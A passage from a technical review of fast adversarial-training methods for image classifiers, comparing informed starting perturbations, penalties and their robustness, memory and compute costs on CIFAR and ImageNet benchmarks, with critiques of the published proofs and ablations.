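One possible difference is that the program adds up gradients instead of their signs. MI-FGSM, the best-known attack with momentum, divides each gradient by its ℓ1 norm and sums the results. If a pixel's gradient was +0.010 in one epoch and −0.002 in the next, and the old term is weighted by 0.3, the sum of signs is 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, but the sum of gradients is 0.003 − 0.002 = +0.001, so the stored perturbation moves in the opposite direction. Under such a rule, a large old gradient can outweigh a small new one, and FGSM-MEP would be a different method from FGSM-EP. Finding out which rule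 the program uses requires checking the line that updates the sum in the code Jia and colleagues released. Until that is checked, we can't conclude from the paper that momentum helps or that it has no effect.

### Weighting and mixing old perturbations

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge*, object to FGSM-MEP on other grounds. It gives the signs from a failed attack the same weight as those from a successful one. They therefore measure the quality of each attack by

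$$\Gamma = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{Acc}(x+\delta)}{\mathrm{Acc}(x)}$$

where Acc is the network's accuracy. If it classifies 80% of clean images and 40% of attacked ones correctly, Γ is 0.5. The running sum becomes $m_t = \mu\, m_{t-1} + \Gamma_t\, g_t$, and nothing else in FGSM-MEP changes. They call this start FGSM-WMEP. The full method, FGSM-PGK, combines it with a weighted average of the network's weights.

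Now old signs can outweigh a new one, but only when the attack suddenly gets worse. Suppose μ is still 0.3, Γ has been steady at 0.5, and a pixel's sign has not changed for many epochs. The sum is then about 0.5/0.7 = 0.71, and just over 0.21 of it carries into the next epoch. The old signs outweigh an opposite new sign if its Γ is below 0.21, and a drop that large is typical of catastrophic overfitting. The stored start would then keep moving in the direction from before the collapse. The network would still train on the failed perturbation in that epoch, so any benefit would come an epoch later.

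In a healthy run, Γ changes slowly and the printed rule again reduces to FGSM-EP. Yet Jia and colleagues found FGSM-WMEP the most robust of their starts on CIFAR-10 under every attack they tried, which raises the same question about the code. They also treat the weighting as adding no computation, although Γ requires the accuracy on clean images and neither of FGSM-WMEP's two passes per batch processes those images.

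*Preventing Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduces FGSM-PCO, which trains the network on a blend of the stored adversarial example and the new one. The proportions depend on how well the examples work against the current network. Blending is meant to keep the training examples useful when the newest attack fails, and even to restore a network that has already collapsed. It also shortens the perturbation wherever the two examples differ. With equal proportions, a pixel with a stored change of +8 and a new change of 0 gets +4.

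### A penalty tied to the start

Jia and colleagues add a term to the training loss that uses the stored start a second time:

$$L(\theta,\, x+\delta_{adv},\, y) + \lambda\,\big\|f(x+\delta_{adv}) - f(x+\delta_{pgi})\big\|_2^2$$

Here f(x) is the network's outputs, one number per class. The penalty grows as the attack step changes these outputs more. If a two-class network outputs 2.0 and 1.0 before the step and 1.7 and 1.3 after it, the squared distance is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. With λ = 10 the penalty is 1.8, more than the cross-entropy loss of a network that guesses between the two classes (0.69). Minimizing the penalty makes the outputs at the two points more similar, which should keep the loss smooth around each image.

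Jia and colleagues set λ to 10 in the paper. In the supplement, they also find that 10 works best among values from 6 to 15, but then give 8 as the setting for FGSM-MEP.

Starting from stored perturbations adds no measurable training time, but the penalty does. Training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs took 51 minutes with either random or stored starts, and 73 minutes with the penalty added. The extra 22 minutes are nearly the time needed for a third pass per batch, since one pass per batch takes about 24 minutes over the full run. The attack already computes the outputs at the start, but the penalty also needs their gradients with respect to the weights, which a plain attack step can skip. Pan and Yao found nearly the same percentage increase in their own implementation, where FGSM-PGI took 2,647 seconds and FGSM-RS took 1,902.

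Two-step PGD training takes three passes per batch, like FGSM-PGI, so it is the natural comparison. Jia and colleagues plot its robustness during training but leave it out of their tables.

### How much each part contributes

Jia and colleagues tested each start with and without the penalty. The table shows results for their best checkpoints on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with ten-step PGD training for comparison.

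| Start | Penalty | Clean | PGD-50 | AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (FGSM-RS) | No | 73.81% | 41.26% | 37.07% | 51 |
| Previous batch (BP) | No | 86.51% | 45.77% | 43.30% | 51 |
| Previous epoch (EP) | No | 85.97% | 45.97% | 43.39% | 51 |
| Momentum (MEP) | No | 86.33% | 46.71% | 43.99% | 51 |
| Random | Yes | 84.41% | 50.63% | 46.80% | 73 |
| Previous batch (BP) | Yes | 83.15% | 53.20% | 47.47% | 73 |
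| Previous epoch (EP) | Yes | 82.75% | 53.27% | 47.94% | 73 |
| Momentum (MEP) | Yes | 81.72% | 54.17% | 49.00% | 73 |
| PGD training | – | 82.32% | 52.60% | 48.68% | 265 |

Under AutoAttack, the MEP start alone gains 6.9 points over FGSM-RS, the penalty alone gains 9.7, and the two together gain 11.9. The gains clearly overlap, since switching from a random start to a stored one adds only 0.7 to 2.2 points when the penalty is already in place. Either change alone prevented a collapse within the 110 epochs, which accounts for much of both gains.

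The baseline of 37.07% also makes both look better than they are. FGSM-RS collapsed at epoch 74, and in this schedule the learning rate stays at 0.1 until epoch 100. The best FGSM-RS checkpoint therefore comes from before the learning rate drops, when accuracy is usually still well below its final level, while the runs that did not collapse all benefited from the lower rate. The checkpoint's clean accuracy of 73.81% is about 10 points below that of the other runs, which fits this explanation.

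The results on other datasets support this. FGSM-RS collapsed at epoch 26 on CIFAR-100 but not until epoch 105 on Tiny-ImageNet, after the learning rate had dropped. On Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM-MEP with the penalty led FGSM-RS by 3.5 points (17.56% against 14.08%). With a cyclic learning rate on CIFAR-10, FGSM-RS did not collapse, and the lead was 3.7 points (46.65% against 42.92%). FGSM-MEP and its penalty therefore probably add less than four points to a one-step run that doesn't collapse, and the rest of the larger leads comes from avoiding the collapse.

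FGSM-MEP and PGD training perform almost equally on CIFAR-10, but FGSM-MEP is faster, reaching 49.00% in 73 minutes while PGD training reaches 48.68% in 265. On a wide ResNet, PGD training did better under AutoAttack, with 51.67% against 50.11% for FGSM-MEP, but took 31.9 hours rather than 8.3. In the supplementary material to the FGSM-PCO paper, Wang and colleagues report a similar PGD result on the same architecture, 51.20% at the best checkpoint.

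Pan and Yao's benchmark trains every fast method three times with the same schedule, label smoothing, and weight averaging. The table below also uses the benchmark's CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet results, which Pan reprints.

| Training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 | AutoAttack, CIFAR-100 | AutoAttack, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS | 77.66% | 43.09% | 21.42% | 16.33% |
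| N-FGSM | 78.59% | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| FGSM-PCO | 84.69% | 48.52% | 19.97% | 11.24% |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

FGSM-PGI scores 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than PGD training when both use weight averaging, and it takes 38% of the time on CIFAR-10. That is a good result for a one-step method. It scores 0.8 to 2.1 points higher than N-FGSM but takes 36% more time, and N-FGSM needs neither stored perturbations nor a penalty.

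On CIFAR-10, FGSM-PCO has the highest clean accuracy in the table, but on the two harder datasets it is less robust than FGSM-RS. On Tiny-ImageNet it classified 59.67% of images correctly when they were clean and only 11.24% under AutoAttack. FGSM-CKPT, which also trains on weakened perturbations, shows the same pattern, so the cause may be that blending shortens the perturbations.

These results don't show that a stored start rules out collapse, because they all use a budget of 8/255, and Zhao and colleagues saw FGSM-MEP collapse at 16/255.

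### What Proposition 1 proves

Jia and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why stored starts should work. Their Proposition 1 assumes that the attack moves the perturbation by at most ε in straight-line distance, and that α ≤ ε:

$$\|\delta_{adv} - \delta_{pgi}\|_2^2 \le \epsilon^2$$

The paper concludes that the average length of the finished perturbation is at most $\epsilon/\sqrt{d}$, where d is the number of pixel values, and quotes a bound of $\epsilon\sqrt{d/3}$ for FGSM-RS. It treats the perturbation's length as a sign of how far the attack is from convergence, and infers from the smaller bound that the attack converges faster when it starts from a stored perturbation.

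The assumption does not describe the attack. A sign step changes each of the d values by α, so its straight-line length is up to α√d. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.4, so a step of 8 units can have a length of 443. The assumption limits this length to 8, which is enough for one pixel value to take a full step only if the other 3,071 stay fixed. The conclusion is even harder to accept, because it limits the length of the whole perturbation to 0.14 units, and the smallest change an image file can record in one value is 1 unit.

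Clipping can make the assumption hold even when the conclusion is false. If every value of the starting perturbation is already at the edge of the budget and the gradient pushes it further out, clipping cancels the step. The distance from the start is then zero, which the assumption permits, but the perturbation is still 443 units long.

The proof in the supplement shows where the small number comes from. Jia and colleagues limit each value of the perturbation itself to ε/√d, although the assumption limits only its distance from the start. They then average over starts drawn uniformly from the budget, which describes FGSM-RS, not a stored perturbation. This gives each value a mean square of at most ε²/d. Adding up the d mean squares gives at most ε², so the length is at most ε, but the last line of the proof has ε/√d because it omits a factor of d from the sum.

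The figure for FGSM-RS is also wrong. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's formula for the mean squared length of its perturbation gives $\epsilon\sqrt{d/3}$, or 256 units, when α = 0, which is the length of the random noise before the attack takes a step. At the usual step size of 10/255, the same formula gives 394.

Stored starts do not shorten the perturbation, so their benefit must come from something else. If the step is 8 and each pixel's gradient sign is a fresh coin toss in every epoch, a value spends a third of its time in the long run at each of −8, 0 and +8, and its mean square is 64 × 2/3 = 42.7. The formula gives the same number for a random start with a step of 8. If signs persist from one epoch to the next, as ATTA's transfer results suggest, values stay at the edges for longer and the mean square rises towards 64.

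### Memory

A stored perturbation takes at least as much memory as its image, and usually more, because training code stores it in 32-bit numbers while images need only 8 bits per value. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so a buffer with four bytes per value takes 614 MB. FGSM-MEP needs two buffers, one for the start and one for the running sum, or 1.2 GB in total. Pan and Yao's measurements agree with this, as GPU memory use during training peaked at 2.54 GB with FGSM-PGI and 1.39 GB with FGSM-RS.

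The memory needed grows with the number of images and their size. Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images of 12,288 values each, and two buffers for it take 9.8 GB. For ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels, a single buffer would take about 770 GB, far more than any one GPU can hold. Jia and colleagues therefore ran only FGSM-BP on ImageNet, because it keeps just one batch of perturbations, which would take 77 MB for 128 images.

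In principle, the ImageNet buffer could shrink to 48 GB if every value were −8, 0 or +8, because each value would then need only two bits. This would require steps of exactly ε and a first starting perturbation drawn from the same three values. Two-bit storage would not work for a momentum sum of real-valued gradients.

In the abstract of the FGSM-PGK preprint, Jia and colleagues say that their way of starting the attack improves the adversarial examples "without extra training costs". In the abstract of the journal version, *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior Guided Knowledge*, they write "without extra training time" instead, which is more accurate.

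### Cropped and flipped images

FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP rely on the stored perturbation still fitting the image the next time that image is used in training. Standard training on CIFAR-10 makes this unlikely. It pads each image by 4 pixels on every side, cuts out a random 32 by 32 window, and flips the result left to right half of the time. The window has 9 possible positions horizontally and 9 vertically, so there are 9 × 9 × 2 = 162 versions of each image, and the chance of getting the same one in two consecutive epochs is 0.6%. Between epochs, the window moves by an average of about 3 pixels both horizontally and vertically. With a flip, a perturbation aimed at the edge of a cat's left ear can end up on background on the right side of the image.

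Training code can correct for this by undoing the crop and flip before storing a perturbation, then applying the new crop and flip to the image and perturbation together, as ATTA does. A buffer that covers the whole padded image has 40 by 40 positions instead of 32 by 32, so it takes 56% more memory. Jia and colleagues' published algorithms for FGSM-EP and FGSM-MEP look up perturbations by image number and don't include this correction.

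We can judge how much a mismatch matters from FGSM-BP, which always starts from a perturbation made for a different image. Without the penalty, FGSM-BP was 0.09 points behind FGSM-EP on CIFAR-10. With the penalty, it was 0.47 points behind, and on CIFAR-100 it was 0.76 behind. Either the perturbations in FGSM-EP also fit their images poorly, or a matching perturbation helps very little. In both cases, most of the benefit comes from starting at an earlier adversarial perturbation, and it hardly matters which image it was made for. Wong and colleagues tried the same start in 2020 on a short schedule, where it did slightly worse than random noise.

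FGSM-BP is therefore a sensible default where memory is tight. FGSM-MEP's further lead of 0.7 to 2 points is the reason to store perturbations for the whole dataset, but that lead depends on whatever the method's code does with the running sum.

### A penalty that depends on the attack

Pan objects that the penalty, which compares the network's outputs at the start and end of the attack step, can lead to gradient masking. Training can make these outputs agree by making the network smooth around the image, as intended, or by making it flat only along the training attack's step. He thinks a stored start makes this problem worse, because the network's own earlier gradients produced that start. He prefers to compare with the clean image, which does not depend on the weights. His own method does this, but it needs a third forward computation per batch.

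The results in Pan's appendix do not support his statement that he measured this feedback loop and that it destroys the network's robustness. The run he lists as anchored at the attack's starting point reached 49.85% under AutoAttack, compared with 50.19% for his full method with the same random seed. A version with stronger penalties and no clean images did fail, scoring 5% to 8% on three seeds, but he does not state where its penalty was anchored. FGSM-PGI averaged 49.89% in Pan and Yao's benchmark, with a standard deviation of 0.08 points, so its penalty does not cause a collapse at this budget.

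A milder form of masking could still be present. It would widen the gap between PGD-50 and AutoAttack, since masking weakens AutoAttack less. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Jia and colleagues, the gap with stored starts is 2.5 to 2.7 points without the penalty and 5.2 to 5.7 points with it. The penalty's gain is about a third smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD-50. With a random start, which does not depend on the network, the penalty does not widen the gap (4.2 points without, 3.8 with). On the wide ResNet, the gap is 6.3 points for FGSM-MEP and 3.2 for PGD training.

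This is the pattern to expect if Pan's argument is right, but the gap is a crude measure. In the benchmark, N-FGSM uses no penalty, yet its gap is 5.3 points, close to FGSM-PGI's 5.9. PGD results also overstate FGSM-PGI's robustness. Under PGD-50, it appears more robust than PGD training with weight averaging (55.82% to 54.17%), but under AutoAttack it is slightly less robust.

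## Starting points from universal, learned and label-free perturbations

Storing a perturbation for every training image takes gigabytes on large datasets, and random cropping and flipping mean that a stored perturbation rarely fits the image when it next appears. Other methods get an informed starting point without storing one per image. They share one perturbation among many images, compute a starting point with a small second network, use a pattern tied to the image's class, or average perturbations over recent batches.

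### One perturbation for many images

A universal perturbation is a single change that fools a network on many different images. It solves

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]$$

A universal perturbation is a single δ that must raise the average loss over all images, whereas ordinary adversarial training gives each image its own δ. Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced the idea in 2017. *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) describes their algorithm as starting from zero and going through the images in turn. If the current perturbation doesn't change the network's prediction for an image, the algorithm finds the smallest addition that does, adds it, and projects the sum back into the budget.

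Pan, Li and Yao (2024), in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, arrived at universal perturbations by studying the starting perturbations that FGSM-PGI stores. They found that these fooled a network about as often on cropped and flipped copies as on the original images, while ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations lost much of their effect on the copies. Since one stored perturbation worked across versions of the same image, they asked whether one could also work across different images.

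Their method, FGSM-UAP, keeps a shared perturbation δ and a running sum m of gradient signs:

$$g = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta, y)), \qquad m \leftarrow \mu m + g, \qquad \delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}(\delta + \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(m),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon)$$

The decay factor μ is 0.3, as in FGSM-MEP. The equations describe a single image and don't show how to combine the signs from a batch of 128. If the program averages them, the momentum has an effect, unlike in the printed version of FGSM-MEP. For example, if 70 images have a positive sign at some pixel and 58 have a negative one, the average is +0.09, so an old sum of −0.4, which contributes −0.12, outweighs it.

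Pan and colleagues tried three ways of assigning perturbations to images. The simplest uses one for the whole dataset. The class-based version, CUAP, keeps one per class and picks it by the image's label. The feature-based version, FUAP, lets a small network choose:

1. Run the image through the classifier and take the features from its penultimate layer.
2. Feed them to a two-layer network whose first layer has one output per stored perturbation, and start from the perturbation with the largest output.
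3. Train this small network to predict the image's class from its second layer.

Images of two cats in different poses can therefore get different starting perturbations, and images of a cat and a dog can share one. FUAP keeps 50 perturbations for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 300 for Tiny-ImageNet.

In the FUAP algorithm as printed, the shared perturbation only determines where the attack computes its gradient. The adversarial example is the original image plus a new full-sized sign step. If the perturbation starts at +8 and the gradient sign there is negative, FGSM-EP ends at 0, but FUAP as printed ends at −8.

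FUAP's 50 perturbations and their running sums take about 1.2 MB of memory on CIFAR-10, a thousandth of what FGSM-MEP needs. CUAP on ImageNet, with 1,000 classes and images of 224 by 224 pixels, would need only about 1.2 GB.

Pan and colleagues averaged three runs for each version, using a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and a PreAct ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. The table gives AutoAttack accuracy at the best checkpoint, with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

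| Start | Perturbations kept, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One per image (FGSM-PGI) | 50,000 | 48.97% | 26.50% | 17.56% |
| One for the dataset | 1 | 48.67% | 26.50% | 18.07% |
| One per class (CUAP) | 10 | 48.77% | 26.48% | 18.33% |
| Chosen by features (FUAP) | 50 | 49.18% | 26.63% | 18.56% |

A single perturbation, which carries no information about the image or its class, does about as well as 50,000 separate ones. Using a perturbation for each class adds at most 0.26 points. The gain may be small partly because a CIFAR-100 batch holds only 1.3 images per class on average, so each update of a class perturbation is based on one or two images. Choosing perturbations by image features adds 0.1 to 0.5 points, and Pan and colleagues found that FUAP performs about the same with 30, 50 or 100 perturbations.

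The lead over FGSM-PGI on Tiny-ImageNet is doubtful. The 17.56% matches the published result for FGSM-MEP, which apparently comes from a run without weight averaging, while all the FGSM-UAP runs use it. The FGSM-UAP runs also all use the FGSM-PGI penalty with λ = 10. Pan and colleagues report no run with a random start under these conditions, so their results don't show how much a universal perturbation adds to the penalty and the averaging. The FGSM-PGI ablation suggests a gain of about two points on CIFAR-10.

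Only relative speeds are reported, not training times. Training with a single or a class-based perturbation needs the same passes as FGSM-PGI and runs about 3.6 times as fast as PGD training. FUAP adds one forward pass per batch.

### A small network that produces the start

Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization*, train a second network, the generator, to propose a start for each image. They call the method FGSM-SDI, for sample-dependent initialisation. The generator takes the clean image x and the sign of its gradient, three colour channels each:

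$$s_x = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)), \qquad \eta = \epsilon\, G(x, s_x; \phi)$$

Here φ stands for the generator's weights, and its outputs lie between −1 and 1, so the start η always fits the budget. An FGSM step from x + η, clipped as usual, gives the finished perturbation δ(φ). The two networks have opposite objectives:

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta(\phi), y)\big]$$

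The generator can learn from only some of the pixels. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so no gradient flows back through the attack step, and the generator affects the loss only by moving the start itself. With a step of +8, a start of +3 reaches 11 and clipping returns it to 8, so a small change to the start makes no difference. A start of −3 ends at +5, and raising the start would raise that value. With steps of this size, the generator therefore learns to avoid starts in the opposite direction to the step.

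The generator has three layers. If its middle block contains the usual two convolutions, it has about 79,000 weights, compared with about 11 million in a ResNet-18. Training updates the generator once every 20 batches. The main added computation is the pass on the clean image, which brings FGSM-SDI to three passes per batch, the same as two-step PGD training.

Jia and colleagues therefore compared it with PGD training using few steps, and also removed each of the generator's inputs in turn. These results are for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

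| Training | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, last | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-2, steps of 4/255 | 86.28% | 44.47% | 44.14% | 77 |
| PGD-4, steps of 2/255 | 86.15% | 45.11% | 44.60% | 119 |
| FGSM-SDI, image only | 73.34% | 36.72% | 0.00% | – |
| FGSM-SDI, gradient only | 86.08% | 44.26% | 44.26% | – |
| FGSM-SDI, both | 84.86% | 48.50% | 47.91% | 83 |
| PGD-10 | 82.32% | 48.68% | 48.93% | 265 |

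When its generator received only the image, FGSM-SDI collapsed, as training from a random start does. When the generator received only the gradient, FGSM-SDI matched PGD-2, which uses the same gradient without a generator. FGSM-SDI gained about four points only when the generator received both. A penalty can't explain that gain, because FGSM-SDI's training loss doesn't include one.

Jia and colleagues also credit the variety of the generated starts, but their comparison doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of knowledge about the image. The PGD runs are also weak controls, because two steps of 4 units from the clean image reach the edge of the budget only when their signs agree, and otherwise cancel out. A run with longer steps or a random start would have been a harder test.

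Other experiments by Jia and colleagues give mixed evidence on whether a generator works better when it follows the current network closely. Training the generator for several iterations at each update improved robustness, particularly early in the run. But updating it more often than every 20 batches made the classifier less robust, which they call surprising.

FGSM-SDI's advantage is smaller when the baseline doesn't collapse. On a 30-epoch cyclic schedule, it reached 46.21% accuracy under AutoAttack in 23 minutes, compared with 42.92% in 15 minutes for FGSM-RS and 46.83% in 71 minutes for PGD-10. FGSM-MEP with its penalty did slightly better than FGSM-SDI on a cyclic schedule. But FGSM-SDI stores nothing per image, so it can run on ImageNet. At 8/255 on that dataset, its ResNet-50 kept 21.61% accuracy under PGD-50 after 66.8 hours of training. PGD training took 211.2 hours to reach 21.17%,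 and FGSM-RS ended at 0%.

### Label leaking

The idea that a perturbation can reveal the correct label predates the backdoor explanation of catastrophic overfitting. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), an FGSM-trained network classified 76.6% of clean images correctly but 86.2% to 88.7% of FGSM examples, depending on the budget. With an attack that didn't use the correct label, accuracy was 77.3% on clean images and 72.0% to 73.4% on attacked ones.

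The paper named the effect label leaking. It defined a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made using the true label but misclassifies the corresponding example made without it. It recommended testing robustness with one-step attacks that don't use the true label.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found the same rise in accuracy when the attack had no access to true labels, and offered a different explanation. In its networks, the gradients at the clean image and at the FGSM example were slightly negatively correlated for some small budgets, so a step along the gradient could lower the loss. Such a step makes the image easier to classify even if the perturbation doesn't reveal the label. High accuracy on FGSM examples is therefore not enough to show that labels leaked.

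### Removing label information: LIET

*Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) offers more direct evidence, because it moves perturbations from one image to another. The method, LIET, uses a uniform grey image, which contains no object. It computes an FGSM perturbation for the grey image as if it belonged to class c:

$$P_c = \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_{\text{grey}}, c))$$

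FGSM raises the loss for class c, so adding $P_c$ to a photograph should make the network less likely to choose that class. After catastrophic overfitting, adding $P_c$ can have the opposite effect.

The effect depends on the budget. At 16/255, $P_c$ appears to have moved an average of 44% of images into class c over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 27 points. At 8/255, the average was 10.5%, which is about chance level for ten classes. Label information may also drive the collapse at 8/255, but testing with a grey image doesn't show it.

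During training, LIET uses these patterns as its start:

1. Compute $P_c$ for every class, and recompute it every 10 batches on CIFAR-10 or every 20 on the other datasets.
2. For each batch, add the pattern of each image's own class or subtract it, with equal probability.
3. Compute the FGSM step at the shifted images.
4. Train on the result with softened labels and a penalty on the difference between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images.

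The pattern appears with either sign equally often, so a linear filter's response to it averages to zero. A deep network could still learn that a pattern and its negative indicate the same class, so the random sign alone may not remove the cue. LIET also replaces 10% to 50% of each pattern's values with random noise at 8/255, which makes the pattern harder to recognise.

The grey images add less than half a percent to the computation on CIFAR-10. In the LIET experiments, which used weight averaging throughout, a ResNet-18 gave the following results on that dataset:

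| Training | AutoAttack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 47.97% | 22.50% | 74 |
| FGSM-UAP | 49.36% | 0.03% | 109 |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.73% | 0.11% | 100 |
| LIET | 50.01% | 25.22% | 101 |
| PGD-10 | 50.26% | 25.09% | 358 |

At 8/255, LIET leads FGSM-PGI by 0.28 points, which is weak evidence that it is better, given standard deviations of 0.09 and 0.17 points over three runs. The two methods also use different penalties and labels, so the lead doesn't isolate the effect of the starting point.

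LIET does far better than the other informed starts at 16/255, but there it takes much of its method from N-FGSM. It replaces between none and all of the pattern with noise of up to twice the budget, and it doesn't clip the result. N-FGSM, which uses the same range of noise without label patterns, also avoids the collapse. LIET gains a further 2.7 points, but its clean accuracy is 52.72%, ten points below N-FGSM's.

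### Sorting examples by what the attack does to them

Tong, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Taxonomy Driven Fast Adversarial Training*, looked for the cause of the collapse in individual training images. They sorted them by the network's prediction before and after the one-step attack:

| Case | Clean image | Attacked image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct | Wrong |
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 3 | Wrong | Same wrong class |
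| 4 | Wrong | Correct |
| 5 | Wrong | Another wrong class |

In case 4, called label flipping, the network misclassifies the clean image but classifies the attacked image correctly. When a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM-RS on CIFAR-10 collapsed at epoch 91, case 1 almost disappeared, and most of the misclassified clean images moved into case 4. This could be label leaking, but it would also happen if the attack step overshot a peak in the loss and landed where the loss is lower.

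Tong and colleagues then trained networks while attacking only some of the images. Test accuracy swung sharply when they attacked only the misclassified images, but not when they attacked only the correctly classified ones. They conclude that adversarial examples made from misclassified images destabilise training. But the selection rule could also contribute to the swings, because the set of attacked images changes whenever the network's clean accuracy changes.

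Their method, TDAT, starts each batch from an average of earlier batches' perturbations:

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}(\bar\delta + \epsilon\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\bar\delta, \hat y)),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon), \qquad \bar\delta \leftarrow a\,\bar\delta + (1-a)\,\delta$$

Here $\hat y$ is a softened label and $a$ sets how slowly the average $\bar\delta$ changes. As in FGSM-BP, each stored perturbation is the starting point for a new, unrelated image in every batch, but the averaging shrinks whatever differs between images. With $a = 0.9$ and signs that vary at random between images, the average would be less than 2 units per pixel value. Each position in the batch would then start from its own weak universal perturbation.

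TDAT also softens the labels progressively during training and adds a penalty that is larger for images the network is unsure of. Together, the starting point, softened labels and penalty improved PGD-10 accuracy over earlier fast methods by 1.59 points on CIFAR-10, 1.62 on CIFAR-100, 0.71 on Tiny-ImageNet and 1.26 on ImageNet-100. Tong and colleagues state that TDAT needs almost no additional computation or memory. This is right for memory, since TDAT keeps only one batch of perturbations, but the penalty adds computation because it uses the network's outputs on clean images, which plain FGSM-RS never computes.

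### Knowledge or variety?

The starts differ in what they depend on, and most of them come with other changes to training:

| Method | The start depends on | Other changes to training |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM-UAP, single | Recent gradients over the whole dataset | Penalty, weight averaging |
| CUAP | Recent gradients for the image's class | Penalty, weight averaging |
| FUAP | Recent gradients for images with similar features | Penalty, weight averaging |
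| FGSM-SDI | The image and its current gradient | None |
| LIET | The current network's pattern for the class | Noise, penalty, softened labels, weight averaging |
| TDAT | Recent gradients over unrelated images | Penalty, softened labels |

Knowledge of the image adds at most half a point in the FGSM-UAP ablations but about four points in the FGSM-SDI ablations. The penalty may explain the difference, since a stored start also gained much less in the FGSM-PGI ablation once the penalty was added. Adding the penalty to FGSM-SDI would test this explanation. If it is right, FGSM-SDI's lead over a random start should shrink.

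The variety of the starting points may also explain the gains. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), an extended version of TDAT, says the averaged start helps by making adversarial examples more diverse, not by carrying information about the images. For FGSM-SDI, an experiment could separate the two explanations by giving each image the start that the generator made for a different image in the batch. The starts would be just as varied and take the same compute, but they would no longer match their images. Jia and colleagues did not run this experiment. The closest existing comparison is between FGSM-BP and FGSM-EP, where starting from another image's perturbation lowered accuracy by less than half a point on CIFAR-10.

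## Penalties that keep one-step attacks strong

Many methods with an informed start also add a penalty to the training loss. In the FGSM-PGI experiments, the penalty improved robustness more than the start did. A better start helps one gradient step reach a high loss on the current network, while a penalty changes the network so that one step reaches a high loss more reliably.

FGSM is exact if the loss is linear, so suppose that it is nearly linear and never differs from the linear prediction by more than γ within the budget. FGSM picks the perturbation with the highest predicted loss. No other perturbation can exceed that prediction by more than γ, and the loss at the FGSM example falls short of it by at most γ. Therefore

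$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(x+\delta) - L(x+\delta_{FGSM}) \le 2\gamma$$

The parabola used earlier to explain catastrophic overfitting, L(δ) = 2δ − 2δ² for δ between −1 and 1, has γ = 2. FGSM's full step ends at a loss of 0, while the peak is 0.5. If training reduced the curvature tenfold, to L(δ) = 2δ − 0.2δ², γ would fall to 0.2 and the full step would reach 1.8, the highest loss within the budget.

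### GradAlign: a penalty on the gradient's direction

Andriushchenko and Flammarion turned gradient alignment, their measure of linearity, into a penalty called GradAlign. They add this term to the loss on FGSM examples:

$$\lambda\,\Big[1-\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big], \qquad \eta\sim\mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon,\epsilon)^d$$

For an image with only three values, the gradient might be (2, −1, 2) at the clean image and (1, 2, 2) at the noisy one. Their dot product is 2 − 2 + 4 = 4, and both vectors have length 3, so the cosine is 4/9, or 0.44, and one minus the cosine is 0.56. With λ = 0.2, the setting for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, this adds 0.11 to the loss. The second entry has changed sign, so FGSM would lower that value from the clean image and raise it from the noisy one. Making either gradient longer would not change the cosine.

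GradAlign takes a lot of computation because its penalty contains gradients, and training has to differentiate them. Suppose a network has a single weight w and the loss ½(wx − y)². The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is w(wx − y). To reduce a penalty on that gradient, training has to differentiate the gradient with respect to w, which gives 2wx − y. In a deep network, the software must record every operation of the first backward computation and then work backward through that record. This is called double backpropagation, and it also uses more memory. On ImageNet, Andriushchenko and Flammarion had to reduce their batches from 224 to 180 images in one training phase and from 128 to 100 in another.

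They report that GradAlign makes FGSM training about three times slower. In *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization*, Lin, Yu and Liu (2024) measured GradAlign at 36.1 seconds per epoch on CIFAR-10, compared with 11.0 for FGSM-RS and 59.1 for PGD-10. At that rate, GradAlign takes as long as PGD training with five or six steps. *Fast Adversarial Training with Adaptive Step Size* gives a lower estimate of nearly twice the time of other fast methods.

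GradAlign prevented collapse at budgets up to 32/255 on CIFAR-10. It also kept two-step PGD training from collapsing at 16/255. On ImageNet, plain FGSM training did not collapse at 2/255 or 4/255, so there was no collapse for GradAlign to prevent.

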